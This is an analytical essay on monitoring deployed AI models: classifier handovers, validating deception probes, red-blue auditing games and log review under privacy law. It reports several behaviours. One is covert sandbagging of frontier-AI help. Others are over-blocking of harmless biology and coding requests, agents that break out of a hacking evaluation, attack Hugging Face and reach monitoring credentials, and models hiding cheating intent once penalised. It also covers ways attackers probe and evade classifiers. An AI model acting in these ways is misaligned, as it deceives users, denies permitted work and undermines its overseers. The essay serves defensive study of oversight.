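The 30-minute limits reported for OpenAI's internal monitoring refer to three different things. AI News describes an earlier system for internal coding agents, in which the model GPT-5.4 Thinking reads the record of each session and assigns a severity within 30 minutes after the agent has finished. OpenAI's own post of August 2026 sets a 30-minute target for alerting staff. It also says that when a violation of a critical security boundary is likely, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the flag is false.

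OpenAI does aim to send an alert within 30 minutes, as reported, but it has not published how often it meets that target. If the second period starts when the first ends, the activity could continue for an hour after the monitor surfaced it. Alerts this slow suit damage that builds up over a long task. An agent can delete a database in seconds, so an irreversible command needs a check before it runs, like the one in Claude Code.

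The rule for uncertain cases is sensible, however. The teams can pause the work without proving that something is wrong. A mistaken pause wastes some of OpenAI's computing time and annoys a researcher, while mistakenly letting the work continue could lead to another break-in.

### Claude Fable 5 and the handover to a weaker model

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, together with Claude Mythos 5, a version for a small number of approved organisations. Both use the same underlying model, and Fable's safeguards are the difference between them. According to Anthropic's launch post, when Fable's classifiers flagged a request for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, or for distillation (copying a model's abilities from its output), the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice.

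Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that high-risk requests go to Opus 4.8 because it lacks the reasoning ability to complete them. An innocent user still gets a decent answer, while an attacker gets only what the weaker model can provide. The handover therefore prevents only harm that the stronger model could enable and Opus 4.8 could not. It would not help against someone who also wants to copy the weaker model's reasoning. That may be why Opus 5 blocks such attempts outright, as Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains, even though it hands some hacking requests to Opus 4.8.

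The capability gap between Fable and weaker models was small in the case that caused Anthropic the most trouble. Researchers at Amazon got past Fable's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 and several other weaker models could find the same ones. Anthropic still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and admits that it flags harmless coding and debugging more often. For these requests, users got more false alarms even though the handover was to a model that could also find the vulnerabilities.

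Anthropic had expected complaints about over-blocking because it deliberately set the classifiers to catch requests that were probably harmless. It called this a "safety margin" and made it much larger than in any earlier launch. A larger margin catches more borderline attacks, and someone who gets slightly past the classifier may reach only harmless material. In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no handover, but most biology and chemistry requests were handed to Opus 4.8. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" had triggered a handover, though it no longer did when the article appeared.

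*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that several outside organisations could not fully evaluate Fable because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On one test, ProgramBench, the handover rate was 100%. A score from a test with handovers reflects a mixture of the two models.

A fourth restriction caused more anger than the other three. Fortune (2026) reported that when a user asked for help with developing frontier language models, Fable would deliberately give a less effective answer without telling the user it was doing so. Anthropic had mentioned this in the model's system card and estimated that it would affect 0.03% of traffic. At the hypothetical provider with 10 million exchanges a day, that would be 3,000 a day. A user who received one of those answers might rely on faulty advice, with no reason to check it or ask another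 model.

Anthropic reversed its decision a day after the launch. In a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), the company explained that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. It said an invisible one can have a narrower target and produce few false positives. Anthropic called its choice to make the safeguard invisible "the wrong tradeoff", apologised, and began visibly routing these requests to Opus 4.8. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

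The biology classifier took longer to fix. In August, Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it had launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months. It had since rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in much more detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on new data produced from the revised rules. In Anthropic's own testing, biology handovers fell by about 85%. The change mainly helped users asking about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork. Queries about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, so Anthropic did not consider Fable usable for professional biology.

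The 85% figure counts all handovers, whether right or wrong. Anthropic verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content but published no miss rate with the figure, so outsiders can't tell whether the classifier became more accurate or partly just more permissive. A later figure for cybersecurity has the same problem. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced 60% fewer false positives and attributed part of the drop to a policy change that lets users search for vulnerabilities with the model but not write exploits for them.

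### Notice and appeal

Anthropic's argument for hidden safeguards has some force, because an attacker who sees every block can change one word at a time until a request gets through. In one of its tests, Anthropic uses an automated attacker of this kind, which restarts or goes back a step whenever the system blocks it. But a user who doesn't know about a decision can't correct it or appeal against it, and the provider loses the reports that would reveal its false positives. Secrecy is especially hard to defend when the provider weakens an answer, because the user pays for deliberately worse work. A provider can instead tell the user that a classifier intervened, and in which category, without revealing the score or the exact trigger.

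Anthropic now tells users when a classifier has intervened. On the API, the response to a blocked request includes a field naming the classifier responsible, according to Anthropic's billing guide for developers. In the apps, a notice explains that the conversation has switched to a weaker model, and a label shows which model answered. Users may still not understand what went wrong, because the classifiers check files, search results and stored memories as well as what the user typed. The conversation stays with the weaker model until the user switches back, and the classifier may then flag the original request again if it is still in the conversation.

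Anthropic also makes probing more expensive by charging API customers for some refusals even when the model has written nothing. The charge applies to biology, distillation and frontier model development, where refused requests may be part of a coordinated attack. Anthropic chose these categories because their false positive rates are the lowest. At Fable's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, a probe of 1,000 tokens costs one cent. An attacker can send 100,000 of them for $1,000, so the charge deters only those who probe on a very large scale. An honest researcher whose request includes a 100,000-token document can pay up to a dollar for a wrong refusal, far more than the attacker pays per probe.

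*Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, a repost of a statement from Anthropic's developer account, ClaudeDevs, lists three ways to report a mistaken flag. Claude Code users can send feedback with a command, app users can click a thumbs-down button, and API customers can submit an appeal form. Anthropic says the reports help it tune its classifiers. Tuning benefits future users, but it is not the same as a decision on one person's case.

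A user probably doesn't need a proper appeal over a single withheld answer, because they can rephrase the question or use a weaker model, but a suspended account does require one. The provider should tell the user which rule it believes they broke and roughly when, and someone who did not make the original decision should review the case. If the provider has kept no log, the user may have to supply the conversation, and nobody can easily confirm that it is complete.

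People whose legitimate work keeps triggering flags need an alternative to repeated appeals. Anthropic runs verification programmes for security and life-science organisations, which establish who the customer is and what it does before the work begins. The text of a request cannot provide this evidence. The programmes help individual researchers less, and they do not cover every model. For example, Opus 5.5 was not available in the cybersecurity programme in autumn 2026.

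### How many flags should remove a model

Grosse's response to more than a handful of high-concern flags is to withdraw the model. The hypothetical provider gets about 5,000 flags a day, or one every 17 seconds, so if a handful means five, it would have to withdraw its model less than two minutes after launch. To have a 95% chance of getting no more than five false flags in a year, it would need to average no more than about 2.6 over the year's 3.65 billion exchanges. That is a false positive rate of one in 1.4 billion, about 700,000 times lower than that of Anthropic's latest system.

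Grosse assumed features that activate very rarely in harmless use, so this does not refute him, but it does mean that his rule cannot be applied to the flag counts of current content classifiers. Watching for a rise in the total would not help either. Chance alone would make 5,000 daily flags vary by about 70 from one day to the next, which would hide half a dozen real cases. A rule based on unreviewed flags would also be easy to abuse, because anyone who found a prompt that reliably triggers the classifier could take the model offline by sending that prompt six times.

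The alternative is to count only the flags that a reviewer has confirmed, but to justify withdrawing the model, the review has to establish that the harmful plan came from the model. The same provider catches nine catastrophic exchanges a day, so counting every confirmed flag would exceed the limit within the first day. In those nine exchanges, users are asking for help with weapons, and the proper response is to act against their accounts and improve the safeguards. If only plans that came from the model count, a very low limit is reasonable, because each confirmed case is evidence about every session.

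OpenAI's pause of its long-running model came close to this. A few well-understood cases were enough for the company to act, without thousands of flags, and it restored limited access after retraining the model and testing the new monitor. Pausing a model that only employees use is also much easier than withdrawing one from the public.

The suspension of Fable 5 illustrates the disruption a public withdrawal can cause, although classifier flags did not prompt it. On 12 June 2026, after learning of the Amazon report, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. General access to Fable returned on 1 July, nearly three weeks later. A provider that withdraws a model by mistake should expect a similar disruption, even if it finds the mistake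 within days.

A workable version of Grosse's rule would let an unreviewed flag end a session, but count the flag towards withdrawal only after someone has traced the behaviour to the model. The withdrawal limit must also account for sessions that nobody may read, because Grosse's fallback of contacting the user will not always get an answer. If reviewers can examine only a tenth of the flagged sessions and those are typical of the rest, one confirmed case suggests about ten in total, which is more than a handful.

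## Testing the classifier before relying on its flags

To set a threshold, a provider needs to know its classifier's recall, but it can't measure recall directly for catastrophic harm. The hypothetical provider from the earlier examples handles 10 million exchanges a day, ten of them catastrophic. An employee who read 1,000 randomly chosen exchanges every day would find a catastrophic one about every three years. Reading the flagged exchanges is quicker but reveals nothing about the harmful ones the classifier missed. The provider therefore has to estimate recall on substitutes, such as old attacks, attacks it pays for, or models that researchers have trained to misbehave, and then argue that real cases would look similar.

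### What a clean test proves

Suppose the classifier catches all n harmful cases in a test. If its true miss rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation 3/n is accurate enough once n is above about 30. The same formula gives an upper limit on the false positive rate when the classifier flags none of n harmless exchanges.

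| Trials without an error | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million |

A single error raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

The hypothetical provider handles 3 million exchanges in about seven hours, so it could quickly show that its classifier's false positive rate is below one in a million, if it is. Applying Grosse's withdrawal rule to raw flags would require a false positive rate of about one in 1.4 billion. To show that, the provider would need 4.2 billion harmless exchanges without a flag, which is 14 months of its traffic.

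Harmful cases are much scarcer. In a sketch for Anthropic, Grosse imagines validating the monitored features on three model organisms. Catching all three would be compatible with missing 63% of others like them. Grosse wants the three to represent the most plausible forms of malign AI, so the argument depends almost entirely on how well the researchers choose them. Anthropic's Samuel Bowman explains in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (2025) that safety cases in other industries rest on decades of frequency statistics, which AI safety doesn't have.

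The trials also have to be independent. Three hundred rewordings of one request for a nerve agent may amount to little more than one trial, because a classifier that flags the first will probably flag the rest.

Even 300 independent trials give no such guarantee against an attacker who adapts, because the bound applies only to cases drawn in the same way as the test cases. Suppose a classifier misses one style of attack in 1,000. A test on 300 randomly chosen styles would find no misses 74% of the time, and the provider could correctly report a miss rate below 1%. An attacker who keeps trying new styles has a 95% chance of finding one that the classifier misses within 3,000 attempts. The attacker can then use that style every time, which brings the miss rate for their attacks close to 100%.

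### Old attacks, paid attackers and real traffic

The easiest test uses harmful examples that the developer kept out of training, but its result depends heavily on which examples the developer chooses. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* trained the detector HERALD on one public collection of prompts and tested it on eight sets. Applied to a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, HERALD had an F1 score of 98.4 on a set of simple dangerous requests and 64.9 on ToxicChat, which comes from real users' conversations. Another safety model in the same comparison scored 97.6 on HarmBench, a standard set, but 66.1 on WildJailbreak, a set built around disguised requests.

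Small mistakes in the procedure can matter as much as the choice of examples. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in 2025 that their deception probe, known as the Apollo probe, had a recall of at least 96% at a 1% false positive rate. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work in *Did you lie?* and found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. After they corrected it, recall was 73.2%.

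Paid red-teamers adapt their attacks to the classifier, which a test on old examples can't reproduce. Their work gives the provider an estimate of how much effort an attack takes, like the hours that Anthropic recorded for its weapons classifiers. Someone more skilled may still succeed where they failed, as experts outside the reward programme did against one version of those classifiers.

The provider also has to measure how useful the answers are after an attack. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks of the kind that had defeated their older classifiers. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of difficult science questions correctly, but only 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other. An attacker who gets past the classifier this way therefore gets considerably worse answers. Cunningham and colleagues still consider such attacks a serious problem, because the large difference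 between the two results suggests that other attacks could degrade the answers less.

Scoring real traffic in a shadow deployment gives the provider a realistic flag rate before any flags affect customers, but no estimate of recall. Somebody has to label the flags to learn which were right, which is difficult when the logs are private. Attackers also have no reason to change their behaviour while nothing is blocking them, so the traffic may become harder to classify after launch. The provider can at least insert its own harmful exchanges and check that the complete system flags them, which would reveal software faults that a test of the classifier alone can't find.

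### Model organisms that may not be lying

These methods don't help much with a model that misbehaves on its own initiative. There are few real examples to set aside for testing, and a person typing prompts can't imitate a model with a hidden goal. Researchers therefore train model organisms, which are models deliberately given a problematic property, but it's surprisingly hard to know whether the training produced that property.

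A model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes that the sky is blue. Training may instead have changed its belief or taught it to repeat the sentence as a reflex. In either case, a lie detector would be right to give it a low score, but the test would count that score as a miss. Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute surveyed seven families of existing model organisms and found little evidence that the models held the beliefs that their supposed lies contradicted.

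The researchers then built 13 organisms from two versions of Qwen, a family of open models from Alibaba. One kind treats the user as female but denies knowing the user's gender, and another deliberately underperforms on maths questions in English. The models mention the hidden behaviour in their reasoning but deny it in their answers. To check that the belief extended beyond the training examples, they gave the gender organisms tasks such as translating a sentence into French, where the grammar depends on whether the speaker is a man or a woman. The organisms showed the trained belief in 60% of cases with the older Qwen model and 78% with the newer one.

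The table compares three detectors on these organisms and on ordinary models told to lie. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of honest answers that the detector does not flag, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | What it uses | Median balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Median balanced accuracy, trained organisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | Activations during the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
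| Did-You-Lie probe | Activations when the model answers the question "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | The model's leaning towards yes or no on 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

A provider that tested only on instructed lies would have greatly overestimated all three. A fourth detector, a language model that read the organism's reasoning, scored 0.82 on the organisms. But Cooney and colleagues had kept only lies where the reasoning revealed the hidden belief, so they had selected cases this detector could solve. They acknowledge that this is circular. Researchers need some other way to detect a lie before they can prove that an organism is lying, so the test excludes the best liars.

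Part of the drop comes from the threshold, which the researchers had set to flag 1% of ordinary answers. That threshold worked poorly for the organisms, although the Apollo probe's scores did help distinguish harmful cases from harmless ones. Its AUROC, which doesn't depend on any threshold, was 0.75, meaning that a randomly chosen harmful case had a 75% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen harmless one.

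### Larger probes on the same organisms

Hidden goals were much easier to detect in an experiment from October 2026. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 153,000 conversations from 28 sources. In half of the conversations, the assistant states something it has reason to know is false. Their most complex probe reads many tokens and six layers of the model at once. They tested it on eight organisms, seven of which came from Cooney and colleagues. Its AUROC was above 0.90 on five, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two gender organisms, and 0.63 on the maths one.

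The probe did no better than a simpler method, in which the researchers asked the model organism whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". The simpler method had a median AUROC of 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe.

The eighth organism, which was new, steers questions about computer chips towards a fictional cloud company and denies doing so, but only when its instructions identify the user as a business customer. At a 2% false positive rate, the probe caught 94% of the false denials to business customers but flagged only 2% of the same denials to free users. One explanation is that the model doesn't regard itself as having the goal when it is talking to a free user. If so, the probe was working correctly, and a provider that questioned the model only as a free user would have found no sign of the goal.

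Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested whether their probes could detect sabotage by agents. They gave each agent an ordinary task and, in half of the runs, told it to complete a harmful side task too. After every step they added the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", supplied the answers "yes" and "no" in turn, and compared the probe's scores for the two answers. The probes' best AUROC was 98.7%, against 97.7% for the strongest text monitor that could read the agent's actions but not its reasoning.

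A provider has to work at a particular threshold, and these nearly perfect figures don't measure how well a probe does at a single threshold. The table gives the best probe's recall on each of the three largest agents.

| Agent | Best probe at a 1% false positive rate | Recall at 1% | Recall of the same probe at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | Covariance-based, reads many tokens | 73.0% | 93.6% |
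| Kimi K3 | Covariance-based, reads many tokens | 64.5% | 89.2% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | Linear, reads one token | 45.6% | 78.9% |

The probe that did best on Qwen caught only 29.1% on Nemotron, so a provider can't choose a probe based on results from somebody else's model. On Kimi K3, a text monitor built on GPT-6.1 Sol caught 65.1%, slightly more than any probe.

The recall figures count single steps, including every later step once the sabotage has begun. A monitor needs to flag only one of these steps to stop the session, so it would catch more sabotage attempts than the table suggests. False positives also add up across steps. If errors were independent, a harmless 50-step task would have about a 40% chance of at least one false flag at the 1% false positive rate. The researchers also set each threshold on the same steps they used for the test, so the error rates on new tasks could differ.

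Some of the text monitors refused requests, or had them blocked by their own providers, because the transcripts contained so much suspicious activity. For Claude Opus 5.5, this happened on 4.8% of the Qwen agent's harmless steps. Hollinsworth and colleagues counted each refusal as maximum suspicion, so no threshold could bring Opus 5.5's false positive rate down to 1%. A provider that uses a commercial model as its monitor should check for blocked and refused requests before launch.

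It remains uncertain how far results on one kind of deception apply to another. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reports that a standard deception probe did poorly across varied test sets, and attributes this to differences between kinds of deception. Hollinsworth and colleagues used more varied training data, and their results were still improving when the data ran out. *AgentDecept* (2026) repeats a warning from earlier critiques that a probe's score doesn't directly measure what a model believes. This matters little for stopping a session, provided the score rises when the model does something harmful. It matters much more if a developer wants to claim that its model has no hidden goal.

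### Red-blue games

A red-blue game tests the whole procedure, including the people who run it. In Grosse's version, the red team builds a misaligned model that tries to do something harmful in a particular situation without being caught. The red team knows the blue team's procedure but not exactly which features it monitors, and must explain how such a model could plausibly arise in training. The blue team then searches for suspicious features and monitors the model to try to catch it. In Grosse's hypothetical example, the developer's blue team succeeds in every game.

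In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a blue team tried to find models that deliberately underperform in tests. The red team supplied five models, two of which were sandbagging. The other three were harmless, but the red team had given them odd habits to confuse the blue team. After 160 hours, the blue team had classified one model correctly. It had missed one of the sandbagging models and flagged all three harmless ones. It then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models, and classified two of the five correctly. A probe correctly flagged one sandbagging model, but the harmless models' odd habits also set it off, so the team didn't know whether to trust it.

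This inspection took place before release, so it doesn't measure how well a live monitor stops sessions. It shows why a game needs innocent models, since a blue team could otherwise win by accusing every model. Grosse doesn't mention innocent models in the rules.

Grosse had doubts about such games from the start, partly because real misalignment may arise differently from the kind researchers build, which would make catching the model organisms less reassuring. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this concern. The researchers built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour and found that the training method strongly affected how easy the behaviours were to expose. Models that had learned the behaviour from synthetic documents were easier to audit than those trained on demonstrations. Nobody knows which of these an accidentally misaligned model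 would resemble. The game could also be too hard if the red team plants a very specific behaviour that ordinary training would never produce. The required explanation is supposed to prevent this, but the two teams may disagree about what is plausible.

When the game is repeated, later organisms may resemble earlier ones because they are expensive to make, and the blue team can become good at catching that particular kind. Even catching all 56 AuditBench models would leave an upper bound of about 5% on the miss rate. If models with the same hidden behaviour tend to be caught or missed together, there are effectively only 14 trials and the bound is 19%.

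Grosse also found no clear rule for deciding who has won. Suppose the red team wins the first round, the blue team repairs its procedure, and the blue team wins the next nine. The loss tested the old procedure, so only the nine wins count for the new one. They give an upper bound of 28% on the failure rate, and only if the later organisms were new to the blue team. Taylor and colleagues avoided part of this difficulty by fixing a rule in advance. To win, the blue team had to assign every sandbagging model at least a 90% probability of sandbagging, assign every other model at most 50%, and support each accusation with evidence that a referee could follow. They still say that ten organisms, including five from a practice game, and a single blue team are too few for any statistical guarantee.

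A provider can improve on this by holding back a set of organisms built by a separate team and using them only once, after it has finished changing the procedure. If the blue team fails that test, the provider needs a new set before trying again.

### Training against the monitor

A developer with a good monitor will be tempted to use it in training as well, by penalising the model whenever the monitor flags it. Training then rewards the model equally for behaving better and for misbehaving in ways the monitor misses, because both avoid the penalty.

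Suppose a model misbehaves in 1,000 training sessions and the monitor flags 900 of them. If training then removes all the misbehaviour that the monitor can detect, the kinds found in the other 100 sessions remain. The number of flags falls to zero, but so does the monitor's recall on the misbehaviour that is left. After training, a lack of flags is therefore mostly evidence that training removed what the monitor can detect, and no longer good evidence that the model behaves well.

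OpenAI reported in March 2025 that models often state in their written reasoning that they intend to cheat, and that another model can catch them by reading that reasoning. When researchers penalised such thoughts directly, models could learn to hide the intention and keep cheating.

This can also happen by accident. In May 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had unintentionally graded the reasoning of several models during training, including GPT-5.4 mini. It found no clear loss in how well monitors could read the models' reasoning, but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. It kept its policy of avoiding such grading. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticises Anthropic for similar mistakes. It warns that models can also be accidentally trained on honeypots, which are test situations that tempt a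 model to misbehave. A model trained on them may learn to recognise tests.

Grosse's sketch requires keeping the monitored features out of training, but Grosse admits that training on them may turn out to be useful and that a weaker rule might be enough. For example, developers could use one monitor in training and reserve a different one for testing. The two monitors would have to make different mistakes, because otherwise a model that learns to evade the first may also evade the second. Choosing between finished models by their number of flags has a similar but milder effect, since it favours models whose misbehaviour the monitor can't detect.

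A provider can add successful attacks to the classifier's training data without teaching the monitored model to hide anything, but it can no longer use those attacks to test the classifier.

### Nine days in July

The tests above measure whether a monitor produces a flag, but someone also has to understand the flag and act on it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026, and OpenAI didn't identify them as the likely source until 20 July. The timeline below combines accounts from OpenAI, CyberScoop and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

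| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags activity on an internal service that stores software; OpenAI lets the run continue |
| 4 July | The service fails, and OpenAI takes it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the evaluations |
| 8 July | The main attack on Hugging Face begins |
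| 11–13 July | The attack reaches its peak |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data are affected |
| 19 July | An internal tool raises an alert about unusual calls to OpenAI's systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |

The delay was nine days from the start of the peak and a week from its end. Chance played a part in the discovery. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI found some stolen passwords and keys during its own investigation and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already done so, and OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

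OpenAI had no monitor running on the model itself, but it had warnings. The leaders who handled the incident in early July didn't know how significant the message board was, although another team had seen it weeks before. OpenAI has conceded that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. People had already seen these signals and failed to connect them, so a classifier with better recall would not have solved the problem. The attack was probably also harder to recognise because the agents were taking a hacking test, where suspicious commands are normal.

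The agents also got into OpenAI's own systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. An agent with those credentials might be able to interfere with the monitoring. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* accordingly includes the lesson that prevention, detection and mitigation must be independent of one another.

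The case is strong evidence that a provider should monitor a model during testing, before it has any customers. Axios notes that Anthropic and Meta have also reported models breaking into real systems in tests before release. But the case can't be used to estimate how often classifiers miss harm in customer deployments, or how long providers take to respond to it. The attack came mainly from a research model that OpenAI used only internally, in an evaluation of hacking ability. Customers' sessions involve different models, tools and safeguards, and often a user who can notice that something is wrong.

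A provider can measure its response time before a real incident occurs. When Anthropic prepared its first report on the risk of sabotage, most of the work was asking who would see a model's strange behaviour, whom they would tell and how quickly anyone would respond. Bowman says this meant talking to hundreds of people. A provider could check such answers with a rehearsal, planting a harmful session without warning the staff on duty and timing how long it takes before someone with the authority to stop it does so.

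## Reading the logs: what review adds and what privacy rules allow

A person answering an alert starts with little more than a score and a category. To decide whether to halt the work, close an account or apologise to a customer, they need to read the log of what the user and the model did. They can read it only if the provider has kept it and the law and the customer's contract allow an employee to open it.

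### What a reader can find out

When a flagged session could be either a security test or a break-in, a reviewer can check the log for the network owner's permission, such as a signed agreement the user pasted at the start of the session. A good classifier could also take the agreement into account, but it couldn't call the owner to check that the signature is genuine.

Anthropic reviewed logs on a large scale after a classifier failure. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant for internal use switched off the biological weapons classifiers on the platforms where about 50,000 outside contractors tested and rated the company's models. It also stopped the system from recording flags. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the company still had transcripts of about 133 million exchanges, so it used Claude Sonnet 5 to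 review every message the contractors had sent. Sonnet 5 marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk.

The writers' identities explained nearly all of these. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757, and 378 came from red-teamers, whose job was to attack the model. Staff read all of the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served good or bad ends.

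Anthropic concedes that a malicious person could probably have got hired at one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. A clever attacker would therefore hide among the 378 transcripts with the most plausible innocent explanation. Finding nothing in a random sample of 30 is still consistent with about 35 of those 378 being malicious. The review also relied on Sonnet 5 to pick out suspicious transcripts, so it couldn't reveal any that Sonnet 5 missed. Even this limited review was possible only because Anthropic had stored the transcripts.

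Review can also undo a wrong decision. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic received about 52,000 appeals from banned users and overturned about 1,700 bans, or 3% of those appealed. This rate doesn't show what share of all bans were wrong, because guilty users can appeal too, and many wrongly banned users will open an account elsewhere instead of appealing.

A person reading logs can notice harms that a classifier misses because its developers didn't think of them. On 23 July 2026, Anthropic began reading transcripts of its own hacking evaluations. It found some in which Claude might have reached the real internet, and stopped all such evaluations that day. These evaluations ran without the usual classifiers and monitoring, so the episode isn't evidence that people do better than classifiers. But the earliest incidents dated from April, which shows that a problem can sit in a log for months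 before anyone looks. If Anthropic had deleted the transcripts after 30 days, the ones from April would have been gone by July.

Finally, a reader can connect sessions that look innocent separately. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gives an example in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Someone asks about the weaknesses in a company's software, then, in a later conversation, about remote access or what security tools can detect. An automated system can initially link the conversations, but a person may need to work out whether two accounts belong to one attacker or to two colleagues on the same project.

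Sometimes reviewers have no logs to read. The rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes an agent that deleted a large number of jobs on one of Anthropic's computing clusters. The employee who started it was in a group whose AI use Anthropic did not log. Anthropic believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but admits that it can't confirm this. Intent matters when reviewing a misbehaviour flag because a mistake would be a bug, while deliberately deleting other people's jobs would be a reason to withdraw the model.

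### Scanning, storing, reading and training

Arguments about privacy often run together four things that a provider can do with a customer's text.

| Act | What happens | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning | A program scores the text as the model processes it | Neither storage nor a person |
| Storage | The provider keeps the text after the model has answered | No person |
| Reading | An employee opens the text | Storage, in practice |
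| Training | A developer uses the text to change a model or a classifier | Storage, but nobody has to read the text |

Zero data retention (ZDR) prevents prompts from being stored and therefore read, but software still scans them. Anthropic's *Covered Models* (2026), a page on the company's most capable models, states that the real-time classifiers and Anthropic's enforcement systems apply to all traffic, including traffic from customers with ZDR.

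Opting out of training offers even narrower protection. An archived version of Anthropic's privacy policy promised not to train on users' conversations, except those flagged for safety review, which the company could use to get better at detecting violations. A conversation could therefore be used to train a classifier even if the user had never agreed to training. If a biologist's legitimate question was flagged by mistake, training on it might help the next classifier avoid the same error, but the biologist might still want to be asked for consent.

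Anthropic offers some business customers a record of each time an employee views their covered content. According to Anthropic's *Access Transparency*, each entry gives the time, the message's identifier, the employee's department and a reason code, which distinguishes an ordinary safety check from an incident that affects the customer. Automated scanning creates no entries, so an empty record means that no employee has viewed the content, though a program may still have scanned it.

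The record has gaps. An entry may arrive up to two business days after the reading, so the customer can object only afterward. It doesn't name the employee. The service covers the API and Claude Code used through it, but not Claude's chat products for companies or Claude on Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry. It also doesn't restrict what Anthropic's staff may open, which depends on the customer's agreement and on Anthropic's usage policies.

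Some customers encrypt their stored data with a key they control, so they can normally make the data unreadable by withdrawing the key. When Anthropic preserves content for an investigation, however, it re-encrypts that content so that it no longer depends on the customer's key. The customer gets an entry in the record but can't make the preserved content unreadable. This makes sense if the customer is the suspect, who could otherwise destroy the evidence.

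### European rules

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers any log that contains information about an identifiable person. It distinguishes the controller, who decides why and how to process personal data, from the processor, who handles the data on the controller's behalf. Anthropic is the controller when someone uses Claude privately. Under Anthropic's *Privacy Policy*, a company that puts personal data into a prompt is the controller of that data, and Anthropic is its processor.

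That distinction makes monitoring business customers legally awkward. Under Article 28, a processor may act only on the controller's documented instructions, unless EU or national law requires otherwise. If a hospital buys a tool to summarise medical notes, it's unclear whether its instructions also cover searching those notes for signs of a weapons project.

A provider can write the monitoring into the contract as one of the customer's instructions, though this is a little artificial if the customer can't refuse it. Or it can accept that it is the controller for the monitoring, since under Article 28 a processor that sets its own purposes counts as a controller for that part of the work. It then needs its own legal basis and must explain the monitoring to people who may never have heard of it, such as the patients in the notes.

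The main rules that a controller has to follow are these.

| Rule | What the GDPR requires | What it means for a harm monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful basis (Article 6) | One of six grounds, among them consent, a contract, and legitimate interests that the person's own interests do not override | Preventing attacks is a legitimate interest, but the provider must show that the monitoring is necessary for it |
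| Minimisation (Article 5) | Only the data that the purpose needs | A reviewer opens the flagged exchange and enough context to understand it, not the user's whole history |
| Storage limitation (Article 5) | Identifiable data only for as long as the purpose needs | A deletion date, and a reason for every exception to it |
| Special categories (Article 9) | No processing of data on health, religion, political opinions, sexual orientation and similar matters without a specific exception | Legitimate interests are not among the exceptions |
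| Automated decisions (Article 22) | Limits on decisions that a machine takes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects | Banning a professional from a tool she works with may count, while withholding one answer probably doesn't |

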